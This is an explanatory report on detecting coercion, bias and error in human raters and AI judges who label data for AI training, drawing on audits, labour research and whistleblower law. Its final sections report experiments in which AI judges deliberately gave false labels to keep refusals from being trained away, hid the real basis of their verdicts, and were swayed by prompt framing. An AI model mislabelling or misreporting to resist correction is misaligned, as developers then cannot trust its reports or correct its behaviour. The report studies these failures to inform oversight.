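The labelling company Appen describes known-answer items as the most important quality control on its platform. Raters take a quiz of these items before a job starts and get more at random while they work, and the platform automatically removes people who do badly. According to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, exam boards similarly slip answers that experts have already scored into an examiner's pile. An examiner who scores them inaccurately may need retraining or lose the job, and someone else may re-score the pile.

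For AI feedback, where clear answers are scarcer, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend using a few dozen to a hundred items that have clear answers and look like ordinary work. They select the comparisons on which a reward model's predictions are most certain, and experts then remove the doubtful ones. In their experiment with 90 raters, these items separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones better than obvious checks such as "Please select the first option".

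Adding test items helps less than one might expect, because raters adapt. If a company pays a bonus for passing, a rater can save effort by working just well enough to pass, and many results then depend on chance. In the team's model, going from 25 test items to 100 cuts the variance of the pass-or-fail result by a factor of only about 2.4.

Known-answer items catch raters who guess, misunderstand the guidelines or falsify labels throughout their work. They easily miss a rater who falsifies ten labels about one company's product and labels everything else honestly, unless some test items concern that product. They also can't cover close calls, where Wu found that false labels do the most damage. And if a coercer's labels have already corrupted the reward model that picks the test items, that model may assign high confidence to wrong answers.

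### Judging real items again

A back-check is a second, independent rating of an item. It can cover close calls and topics that no test item anticipated. The second rater should work for a different employer and shouldn't see the first label, which might sway her.

But honest people disagree, so one mismatch means little. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, work out how often a rater and an expert should agree:

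P(agree) = (1 + cη) / 2

Here η is the share of items that the rater judges carefully instead of guessing, and c measures how clear the answers are to both the rater and the expert. It is 1 if both always see the same obvious winner and 0 if every item is a toss-up. If c is 0.5, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 75% of the time, and a rater who guesses on a fifth of the items agrees 70% of the time. Telling these two raters apart, with a 10% chance of error in either direction, takes about 520 back-checks.

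The team found that, on three of four real datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 back-checks per rater. A company that could afford that many expert back-checks could have the experts do the rating instead, but it would then need to check the experts' ratings.

The team proposes a cheaper alternative, which is to show a rater some of the same items twice. If a careful rater contradicts herself on 5% of repeated items, one who guesses on a fifth of the items would contradict herself on 14%, and about 65 repeats would distinguish the two. This works well against carelessness but is nearly useless against coercion, because a rater who always obeys the same instruction is perfectly consistent.

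### Changes in a rater's own history

Auditors can also compare a rater's scores with her own past scores, using control charts, which factories developed to detect when a machine drifts out of adjustment. Omar adapts several of these charts to examiners in *Statistical process control charts for measuring and monitoring temporal consistency of ratings*. In *Using Cumulative Sum Control Chart to Detect Aberrant Responses in Educational Assessments*, Wan and Keller (2023) explain one that adds up small deviations until the total looks suspicious.

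A version for raters could work as follows. Let x be 1 if the rater disagrees with the rest of her panel on an item and 0 if she agrees. After each item, the auditor updates a running total S:

new S = max(0, old S + x − k)

Suppose she normally disagrees on 20% of items about a certain product, and the auditor wants to detect a jump to 60%. With k = 0.4, the total usually stays near zero while she behaves as before. After the jump it grows by about 0.2 per item, so an alarm set at 4 goes off after about 20 items. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but delays the warning.

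Like any comparison with a rater's past, the chart misses pressure that began on her first day, and it needs a longer record than the 30 or so labels per rater in NVIDIA's dataset. It would also miss pressure that shifted the whole panel's ratings, because she would still agree with her colleagues.

Re-rating old items can help with that last problem. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes how exam boards rescore answers from an earlier occasion. If a vendor's raters now approve answers they rejected last spring, the cause can't be the answers, which haven't changed.

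### How many labels to re-check

Suppose a rater falsifies a share f of her labels, and an auditor re-checks m of them at random. Each re-check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on an honest label. The chance that at least one lands on a false label is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

If an auditor re-checks 60 randomly chosen labels, the chance of finding at least one false label is 95% for a rater who falsifies 5% of her labels, but only 6% for one who falsifies 0.1%. Reaching 95% for the second rater would take about 3,000 re-checks. Random audits therefore work well against widespread cheating but can easily miss coercion that targets only a few items.

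The auditor must also recognise a false label when re-checking it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two AI models labelling the same safety dataset disagreed on 10 to 20% of items, and it predicts more disagreement between people. At those rates, re-checking 60 of an honest rater's labels would produce 6 to 12 mismatches. If a rater falsified 5% of labels, a sample of 60 would contain about three false ones, which could easily go unnoticed among the ordinary disagreements.

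Both problems shrink if auditors concentrate on the items a coercer would want falsified. Suppose a rater has labelled 2,000 items, 20 of them about one product, and has falsified 10 of those 20. A random sample of 60 would probably contain no false labels, or one. If the auditor instead re-checks all 20 product items and 40 others, the sample includes all ten false labels. An honest rater who normally mismatches on 15% of items would have about a one in 4,000 chance of ten or more mismatches out of 20. That is strong evidence about a single suspect, but if auditors ran the same test on 6,400 honest raters, one or two would fail it by chance.

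To choose the items, auditors could ask which labels someone would pay for. They might start with these:

- items that mention a company, a politician or a product
- safety verdicts close to the line between releasing a model and holding it back
- items on which one vote decided the result, or on which one rater's objection removed the item from the data
- rubrics, because a single rubric can affect thousands of grades

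A separate team could play the coercer and list the labels it would try to influence, and auditors could re-check those. Auditors should keep the list secret and also re-check some other items at random, or a coercer could move to items that nobody checks.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that re-checking can change behaviour comes from Gujarat, India. Since 1996, certain highly polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each factory hires and pays its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement.

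The old system had strict rules on paper, and auditors could lose their licence for filing a false report. Yet auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but properly auditing a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

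The experiment covered 473 factories around two cities and ran for two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories for a package of four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, typically within two weeks.
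4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured some factories under the old system, without warning their auditors. For airborne particles, those auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, but the back-checks put 59% above it. The false readings tended to sit just below the limit, where they would attract little attention:

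| Airborne particles | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-check readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement can't be due only to better firms.

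Average pollution also fell under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest factories cut their emissions. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mostly for extreme violations.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the factories received them all together. Reported pollution jumped just when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had an effect of its own, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. False reporting also didn't disappear, as the second row of the table shows. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

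### Who should hire the auditor of an AI model

In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. Similarly, AI developers usually choose and pay the vendors that supply their feedback. This matters less when the labels train a model, because the developer normally wants them to be accurate. But when the labels support a claim that a model is safe to release, the developer, like a factory hiring its own auditor, has a reason to prefer leniency, and a vendor known for strict grading might lose its next contract.

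The first three changes would carry over quite directly. An outside body could assign a qualified vendor at random, pay it a fixed rate from a fund that all developers pay into, and hire another organisation to re-rate a fifth of the items. That organisation should not sell labels to the developers, just as the colleges in Gujarat could never audit these factories themselves. It could also look for suspicious clustering. If a company releases only models that fail fewer than 5% of safety tests, and its vendors keep reporting failure rates of 4.8%, someone should re-check those ratings.

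Paying for accuracy would work less well for ratings than for pollution audits. Two instruments measuring the same chimney should agree, but two honest raters often don't, so a bonus for matching the back-checker would teach raters to guess the back-checker's opinion. A coerced rater would also lose money for giving in to a threat. A developer could limit the bonus to items with clear answers. Better incentives can't be expected to work as well on a rater who fears for her family as they did on the Gujarat auditors, who were protecting their income.

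Back-checks also need consequences, because a developer that can ignore an audit has little reason to change. The dirtiest factories, by contrast, had reason to fear an accurate report.

### Innocent reasons for a strange record

Raters' standards can shift for many reasons. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studied people who each labelled 200 images in one session and found 18 whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points from the first half to the second. The items being rated may also have changed. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) warns that outside events can alter the data overnight, as the COVID-19 pandemic did.

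Erratic ratings are also poor evidence of pressure. Ghafouri and colleagues examined how 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to disable a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of much the same request. The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points lower on average.

The team also simulated panels of five raters. On 17 prompts, panels of only the more consistent raters reached a different majority verdict from panels drawn from all raters. Panels of only the less consistent raters did so on 11. Age, politics and the other traits the team measured hardly predicted who would be inconsistent.

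A rater who is lenient and erratic because she is unsure may look like someone under orders to approve dangerous answers. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of the majority verdicts, so an auditor who excluded such raters on suspicion could change many results even if nobody was coercing raters. The new verdicts wouldn't necessarily be better, since a rater can apply a mistaken standard consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters improves the trained model, and they recommend reviewing flagged raters before excluding anyone.

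### Asking questions without exposing the rater

Because a coercer may react to any visible inquiry, auditors should start with checks that he and the rater can't see:

1. They find out whether the guidelines or the mix of items changed, and whether her colleagues' labels shifted at the same time. A shift across one vendor points to new training or to pressure from the vendor.
2. They send the disputed items to raters elsewhere as ordinary work, without mentioning a suspicion.
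3. If the pattern remains, someone from outside the vendor talks to her in private, under cover of the same routine or random calls that would hide a response to a duress signal.

The interviewer can ask the rater about workload, confusing guidelines, health and pressure, but shouldn't bring up particular labels. If the rater repeated a question about a label to the coercer, he would learn what the auditors had found.

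Automatic removal is especially risky, since a coercer could get rid of a strict rater by ordering her to fail the known-answer items.

Auditors also need to know which labels came from the same rater. This conflicts with keeping ratings secret unless auditors can link a rater's labels without learning who the rater is.

### What to do with tainted labels

If the evidence suggests that a rater was pressured, the developer should quarantine that rater's labels on the affected topic, as it would after a duress signal, and keep them as evidence.

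The labels that matter most are those that match the coercer's order. If he told a rater to approve every answer about a product, her approvals are weak evidence of what she thinks, while any rejections are probably honest. But keeping only her rejections would bias the data against the product, so the developer should have new raters judge all the items, including the ones she rejected.

When re-rating costs too much, the developer can give doubtful labels less weight in training. Ghafouri and colleagues list this option for unreliable raters. If a label has a probability q of being reversed, its average signal falls to 1 − 2q of its normal strength, so a label with a 20% chance of being false would count for 0.6 and one with a 50% chance would count for nothing. This works better for random mistakes than for coercion, because a coercer's false labels all favor the same result and some of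 the bias would remain.

If a reward model has already learned from the labels, the developer can train a second one without them and compare how the two score answers on the affected topic. If the scores differ noticeably, the developer should replace the reward model and retrain any model that learned from it.

If tainted safety verdicts helped justify a model's release, the developer needs a new panel to repeat the evaluation. If the original result was close, the developer should also restrict the model until the panel has finished.

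## The view that raters need security against their own employers

An audit may show that a vendor's raters approve too many answers, but they will keep doing so if they think they could lose their work for rejecting one. Labour researchers and data workers' groups argue that this can happen without any threat, because whoever assigns tasks, approves pay and can close accounts has power over every label.

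An employer's power over a rater can be large even when the risk of losing work seems small. Suppose a rater earns $400 a month and would need two months to find similar work, so losing her account would cost her $800. If she believes that each unwelcome label raises her chance of losing it by one percentage point, she would expect each one to cost her $8 on average. Rojas interviewed Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan labeller in Colombia who earns between 5 and 25 cents per task, for *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*. Even at 25 cents, she would have to complete 32 tasks to earn $8.

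### How a label can bend without a threat

A vendor can pressure raters most bluntly through deactivation, which means closing a rater's account. Rojas found that most data workers can lose their jobs from one day to the next. If the vendor gives no reason, the remaining raters may look for one in the labels their deactivated colleague gave.

Quality scores can have a similar effect. Suppose a rater rejects two answers about a product, and her score then drops from 92 to 88. The drop might be due to two typing errors, but if nobody tells her that, she may go easier on the product. Nobody meant to change her labels, so this isn't strictly pressure, but a vendor that wanted to change them could lower her score and deny that it was trying to influence her.

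Scores and approvals matter most when pay depends on them. Silva explains in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that crowdwork platforms pay contractors per task, and only if the client approves the work. The client may be the company whose model the rater is judging.

Time limits favour answers that look right. Suppose an answer cites five studies, one of them invented, and checking a citation takes three minutes. A rater with six minutes can check two of the five, so she has a 40% chance of finding the false one. If the platform also forbids skipping tasks, she has to give a verdict she knows she can't support, and she can't avoid a task that someone has pressured her about.

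Confidentiality agreements make this harder to notice. They protect trade secrets, but they can also stop raters from comparing scores or telling an outsider about an improper order. Fuentes had signed one, so she couldn't tell Rojas which company had failed to pay her about $900.

Vendors have reason to fear losing a contract. A single technology company sometimes supplies between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue, according to Silva, and it can usually move the work elsewhere. Managers may pass this fear on to raters, even if the developer never asked for leniency.

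### What it costs to bribe a rater

Insecure work may also make raters cheaper for outsiders to bribe. A rater who cares only about money will refuse a bribe smaller than her expected loss from getting caught. If the chance of getting caught is 5%, that loss is $40 for the rater with the $800 account, $2,000 for an employee whose job is worth $40,000 to her, and almost nothing for someone whose project ends tomorrow. This calculation leaves out conscience, and no study seems to have tested it on raters.

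Higher pay alone would give employers more power over raters. If an unwelcome label adds one percentage point to a rater's chance of losing a $40,000 job, it costs her $400 in expected pay. To resist both bribes and pressure from her employer, she needs a job worth keeping and protection from being fired for her labels.

### When working conditions change what raters prefer

A rater under strain may also judge differently without deciding to. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a model of how this could affect training. They let the score that a rater privately gives an answer depend on her state, s, which includes her mood and attention. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a different probability for each state:

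P(y preferred to y′ in state s) = σ(r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s))

The reward model doesn't learn from any one state. It learns from the average over all the states that raters were in when they gave their labels. In the simplest case, a share f of the labels comes from raters under strain, and the strain changes the probability of choosing y from p₀ to p₀ + δ. The average is:

(1 − f) × p₀ + f × (p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ

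Suppose a fifth of the labels come from raters under strain, who choose y 65% of the time, while the other raters choose y half the time. Then f is 0.2, δ is 0.15, and y wins 53% of all comparisons.

If strain keeps pushing raters in the same direction, its effects don't cancel out as the number of labels grows, even when every rater works alone and judges independently. They would cancel out if one rater's bad day favoured y and another's favoured y′. Otherwise, more data makes the wrong figure more precise without correcting it. The measured share for y would be 53% with a standard error of about 5 percentage points for 100 independent labels, and still 53% with a standard error of half a point for 10,000.

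Correlation between raters also makes the three-point shift harder to detect, though it doesn't change the shift itself. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. These raters provide only about 48 independent judgments, by the same formula as for panels.

Training can then magnify it. To fit 53% instead of 50%, the reward model has to widen the gap between the two scores by about 0.12. Developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, with a strength λ. In the ideal case, the odds of producing y rather than y′ grow by a factor of:

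exp(0.12 / λ)

An even split between the two answers becomes 53 to 47 if λ is 1, and about 77 to 23 if λ is 0.1.

All of this is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their values of f, δ and ρ as illustrations and have not measured the effect in any real pipeline. Most of the public evidence on strain comes from content moderators and safety labellers, and much less comes from people who compare answers. Conditions plausibly affect judgment, because people often form preferences on the spot from cues around them, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. It is much less clear that strain would push thousands of raters in the same direction.

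The pair guess that raters under strain will prefer answers that comfort and validate the user immediately and that take longer to suggest help, especially when the user is in distress. Their planned audit would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model, and measure features such as how early the first validating sentence appears in an answer. This pilot would show whether the measurements are reliable, but it couldn't show that strained raters caused any difference between the versions.

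A developer could test the hypothesis better with its own records, by checking whether a rater's labels shift as she sees more distressing material and whether her colleagues' labels shift at the same time. If labels stayed stable after allowing for topic, model version and guideline changes, that would count against the hypothesis. Testing the reward model on fresh labels from the same workforce wouldn't help, because those labels would contain the same bias.

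The same arithmetic applies to raters' fear about their scores, though no one has measured that effect either. If a fifth of the labels on safety items come from raters who worry about their scores, and worry makes them 15 percentage points more likely to approve, the approval rate on those items rises by three points.

### Taking the levers away

Fairwork, a research project based partly at the Oxford Internet Institute, has turned many of the workers' demands into principles for AI companies. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025) lists a right to appeal against management decisions, explanations for AI systems' decisions, limits on surveillance and a right to organise. In Nairobi, the 800-member Data Labelers Association has pushed for a code of conduct with employment contracts, breaks and psychological support.

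Applied to labels, such remedies could work as follows:

| Lever | Remedy | A new problem to manage |
|---|---|---|
| Pay that depends on approval | Fixed pay for each hour or finished item, whatever the verdict | Careless raters earn as much as careful ones |
| Deactivation | Written reasons, and an appeal to someone outside the vendor | A corrupt rater could keep working during the appeal |
| Unexplained scores | A reason for each lost point | Raters learn which items are tests |
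| Time limits | Limits based on how long careful raters take | Each label costs more |
| A ban on skipping | A paid right to decline | A coercer can order strict raters to decline |
| Confidentiality agreements | An exception for reporting pressure to a union or regulator | Some trade secrets may leak |

Most of these problems have a workable answer. A vendor can suspend a rater with pay while someone hears her appeal, and it can show her some test items that it no longer uses. If a rater declines an item, the platform can send it to another randomly chosen rater and watch for topics that strict raters suddenly start to avoid.

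Organising gives raters information as well as bargaining power. One rater can't tell why her score fell, but twenty who compare notes may discover that everyone who rejected a certain product lost points. Organising is also risky. Rojas reports that GlobalLogic, a Google subcontractor, fired almost 250 people in September 2025 after several had complained about pay and conditions.

There is some evidence that outside assessment can improve conditions. Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian labelling company that employs refugees, made 14 changes during its Fairwork evaluation and finished with 6 points out of 10. But the company had cooperated willingly, and Alyanak and colleagues found at the outset that it had no reliable way to check conditions at its subcontractors. The four vendors in Silva's sample that Fairwork had assessed all scored below 5 out of 10.

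A vendor that depends on one client can't offer raters much security by itself. The developer would have to promise the vendor a steady volume of work and agree not to end the contract over unwelcome verdicts. Developers can set terms for vendors when they want to. Anthropic, for example, told Rojas that it requires pay of at least $16 an hour for data labellers. But developers sometimes say that the vendor is responsible for its own workers, as Google did about GlobalLogic.

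### Why developers want scores and deadlines

Vendors and developers have good reason to object, because some raters guess and some let an AI system do the work. OpenAI's vendors have caught contractors doing the latter. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which false or noisy labels made trained models significantly worse. A company that couldn't score raters or remove the bad ones would pay for useless data, and honest raters would lose work to people who cheat.

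Vendors also dispute that raters lack choices. Scale AI told Rojas that workers can stop a task at any time, and it told Silva that contributors decide when and how much they work. When its subsidiary Remotasks closed Kenyan workers' accounts in 2024, the company said the workers had broken its rules.

The reply justifies checking raters, but not secret reasons or a score that depends on which answer a rater prefers. Comparisons often have no true label, so a score based on agreement may reward obedience as much as care. Even when developers score only test items with clear answers, someone outside the vendor should choose those items so that a manager can't define leniency as the correct answer.

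Deadlines are a poor defence against machine-written work, because an AI system can always meet them. A tight deadline may even tempt an honest rater to use AI. Flagging people who finish implausibly fast would catch more cheating and put less strain on careful raters.

### Whether whistleblower laws cover raters

Suppose a vendor's manager tells raters to mark dangerous answers as safe, and one of them wants to tell the authorities. Whether the law protects her depends largely on who employs her and where.

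California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the reported risk must threaten more than 50 people or a billion dollars in damage. Pressure to favour one company's product would fall far short of that threshold.

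Contractors have no protection under SB 53. Early drafts included them, but legislators narrowed the wording between September 2 and 5, 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) listed the removal of contractors among the bill's changes. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that AI companies worried about trade secrets and people misusing the protections.

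The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a contractor who works full-time for a single company over a long period might gain protection by persuading a court that she is really an employee. European courts have often disregarded the label a company gives its workers. The European Union (2024) notes in its Platform Work Directive that many courts found that platforms directed and controlled workers the platforms called self-employed. A vendor's regular employee in California can rely on the state's general whistleblower law, but only when she reports a violation of the law.

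New York's RAISE Act originally protected contractors and subcontractors. An amendment in March 2026 removed the whole section containing those protections, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Raters there now rely on the state's general law, which the Institute for Law & AI describes as broader than California's because it covers contractors and dangers to public health.

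The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill pending in the US Congress, would cover independent contractors nationwide, and no confidentiality agreement could waive their rights. It defines an employer as whoever pays the worker, including a subcontractor, so a vendor couldn't retaliate against its own raters. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that when people test a developer's model but work for another organisation, the bill may not protect them against the developer. Their paper is about safety evaluators, but a vendor's raters are in much the same position. If a developer asked the vendor to take a rater off the project, the ban on retaliation might not apply to the developer, because it never paid her.

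The EU's Whistleblower Directive has the broadest coverage, including the self-employed and anyone working under contractors, subcontractors and suppliers (European Union, 2024). Koivula and Koch explain in a guide to the directive that it has explicitly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2026, but only if EU law governs the working relationship. A rater in Nairobi with a Kenyan contract would probably have no protection, even if the model she rates is sold in Paris.

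| Law | Protects a contractor whom the developer hires? | Protects a vendor's raters? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, unless a court treats her as an employee | No |
| Federal bill, if it passes | Yes | Yes against the vendor, probably not against the developer |
| EU directive | Yes, if EU law governs her work | Yes, if EU law governs their work |

Even a rater with legal protection may not know whom to report. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a model's provider, but many raters know the provider only as "the client". Vendors could solve this by giving each project a code number that regulators can trace to the developer.

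## The view that AI judges should replace human raters

Secure contracts and whistleblower laws would make human raters harder to pressure, but they could still lose their jobs. Advocates of automation would rather give the work to AI judges, models that produce labels and have no family or income that someone could threaten.

An AI judge is also easier to test than a human rater. An auditor who suspects that a judge favours one company can show it the same answer twice, once with the company's name and once with a rival's, and repeat this for a thousand answers. A human rater would soon notice the pattern. If the developer keeps a copy of the model and its prompt, the auditor can rerun an old judgment a year later. If the judge proves biased, the developer can relabel the whole dataset with a better one at little cost.

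### From written principles to labels

The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. It works roughly as follows:

1. People write a short list of principles, such as a rule to prefer the less harmful answer.
2. A model answers prompts, criticises its own answers against the principles and revises them. The developer trains it on the revised answers.
3. An AI judge compares pairs of new answers and picks the one that fits the principles better.
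4. These labels train a reward model, which then trains the final model as in ordinary RLHF.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that people then mainly choose the principles and no longer produce tens of thousands of labels. A simpler method is to ask an existing model for labels directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that researchers have reported these labels work about as well as human ones for summaries and dialogue.

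Good average results don't show whose preferences the labels reflect. Coyne points out that designers usually choose principles specific enough to include some of their own preferences. The AI judge's verdicts are then no more independent than those of raters who follow the developer's orders. In Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public help choose the principles. In another variation, a model extracts principles from human labels, so pressure on the raters could affect the principles, though people can at least read them.

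### How much judging people still did in 2026

Developers rarely publish how they divide the work between people and AI, so the evidence is patchy. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes AI judges that supply training rewards, grade evaluations and flag suspicious actions by AI agents. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) shows that the company still used crowd workers. But to assess the model's behaviour, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of transcripts and relied heavily on AI models to review them, while its experts read hundreds.

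Developers also spent heavily on people. Mercor's annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026, and most of its work so far has been for leading AI developers (Riley, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, 2026). The company pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each (The Star, *The work of helping AI destroy work*, 2026).

Much of this money pays for rubrics. Software can test whether a program runs, but not whether a financial analysis is good. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to describe what good work looks like, according to 凤凰网. By 2026, AI judges had taken over a lot of the reading and scoring, but people still supplied many of the standards.

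### A judge with a stake in the label

Lynch and colleagues tested whether AI judges change their labels when told what the labels are for. They had noticed a Claude judge mislabelling transcripts in which another Claude model refused an order on ethical grounds. For a controlled experiment, they collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's order on these grounds. In ten, the operator wanted help with experiments designed to distress AI models, and in the other eight, with a system for monitoring citizens or sorting them by their politics.

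The judge had to decide whether the model had followed its operator's instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant", however good the model's reasons for refusing. The researchers labelled the transcripts by hand, and AI judges from OpenAI and Google agreed with their labels.

The team then varied only what the prompt said about the use of the labels. In the standard version, transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would become negative examples and teach future models not to refuse. The reversed version made "compliant" transcripts the negative examples, so a truthful label no longer threatened the refusals. A third version didn't mention any use. The researchers made 90 calls to each judge under each version and later tried two remedies on the standard one:

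| What the prompt contained | Wrong labels, Mythos Preview | Wrong labels, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: a truthful label trains refusals away | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| No stated use | 27.8% | 18.9% |
| Reversed: a truthful label does no such harm | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| Standard, with a stricter definition | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Standard, with an option to decline | 4.4% | 16.7% |

Three other Claude judges gave wrong labels in 62% to 83% of calls under the standard version. The motive was sometimes explicit in their written reasoning. One Sonnet 4.6 judge called the task "a sophisticated attack on the training pipeline itself". Lynch and colleagues concede that "compliant" is a defensible label for a few transcripts, such as those where the model followed a later instruction. But that can't explain why the same judge changed its answer when only the stated use changed.

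The effect also appeared when an AI agent ran a whole test and then labelled the result. Under the standard version, Claude Opus 4.6 mislabelled all ten of its runs, Sonnet 4.6 mislabelled seven, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mislabelled none. Under the reversed version, the three models mislabelled none of their 30 runs.

Judges from other developers did much better on the 18 transcripts. GPT-5.5 gave wrong labels in 11.1% of standard calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%, DeepSeek V4 in 12.2% and Kimi K2.6 in 14.4%. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking developers by these figures because they chose transcripts about things that Claude models tend to treat as morally important and didn't search as hard for subjects that might sway the other models.

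Nobody had bribed or threatened any of these judges. A model has no financial needs, but the consequences of its label can evidently still affect which label it gives. The experiment didn't include human raters, who might balk at the same task, so it can't show that people would be more honest. The size of the effect is still a security concern, because anyone who can edit one sentence of a judge's prompt might be able to change most of its labels on a sensitive topic.

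### Letting the judge decline

The stricter definition in the table classed a model as non-compliant if it refused, delayed or questioned an order, even for ethical reasons. This ruled out some judges' reasoning that a model that refuses a bad order is complying with its developer's wishes.

The two judges in the table gave the same share of wrong labels, but Opus 4.8 gave the correct label in 92.2% of calls and Mythos Preview in only about 18%. Mythos Preview gave no usable label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused to choose.

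With the original, looser definition, the researchers also allowed a third answer, "decline to label". The Claude judges mostly declined, and none gave the correct label. Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of calls. These errors are the hardest to excuse because the judge could have declined without breaking any instruction. GPT-5.5 never declined and gave the correct label in 86.7% of calls.

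A judge that declines to label an item is much safer than one that labels it falsely, because developers can see that it declined. But many automated pipelines would drop the item, and the refusal in the transcript would then never become a negative example, the same outcome as a false label. Developers should therefore count how often a judge declines on each topic and send those items to people.

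Leaving the purpose out of the prompt is another easy precaution. It removed most of the wrong labels in the experiment, and many that remained seem to have come from the loose definition. This precaution may work less well on more capable judges, which could infer the purpose from the task.

### Why written reasons aren't enough

Supporters of AI judges hope people can catch a biased judge by reading its reasoning. This worked for some of the Claude judges, but other experiments are less encouraging.

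Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three Qwen and DeepSeek models judge the same 1,520 answers with and without a sentence about the consequences of their scores. Without the sentence, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of one set of subtly harmful answers as unsafe, but it flagged only 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to the evaluated model being deployed to millions of users. The researchers had expected this warning to make judges stricter.

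A keyword search of that judge's reasoning in 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences. Such a search can miss indirect references, and most of the other shifts were smaller than this one. Still, someone who read only the reasoning would probably have missed the bias.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found something similar when researchers told AI judges about a text's author. A label giving the author's age strongly shifted some judges' verdicts, but their explanations almost never mentioned it. Other AI systems can also pressure AI judges. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that persuasion, deception and threats shift AI overseers' approvals.

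Rerunning the judge with one detail changed is a better test for bias than reading the reasons it gives. All these researchers found the biases this way, and it is hard to do with people. But it only finds biases that someone has thought to test for.

### The problem of identical copies

Suppose a coercer has a 1% chance of gaining control of any one human rater, and the same chance of gaining control of an AI judge's prompt. With thousands of raters on randomly drawn panels, he would control about 1% of the raters and almost none of the panels' labels. If an AI judge replaced them, he would have a 1% chance of controlling every label and would otherwise control none.

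The expected share of compromised labels is 1% in both cases. But panels can correct scattered false labels, whereas nothing inside an automated pipeline corrects a judge that is wrong everywhere.

Taking a majority vote across several runs of the same model removes some random errors, but it makes a shared bias worse. If a misleading sentence gives each run a 70% chance of approving a dangerous answer, a majority of five runs approves it 84% of the time, and a majority of 101 approves it almost always.

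A coercer can therefore target the people who write the judge's prompt or choose its examples, instead of the raters. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge was given a few worked examples before accepting or rejecting answers. When three quarters of the examples were acceptances, its acceptance rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than people's. An equally strong tilt towards rejection had little effect. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) likewise found that changing the recorded outcomes of past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals in every model tested.

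Using several different models as judges brings only a limited gain, as Kohli found with nine AI judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap most between models that are accurate or share a developer or an underlying design. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), mistakes also become more similar as models become more capable. If that trend continues, judges will get worse at catching each other's mistakes even as they make fewer of them.

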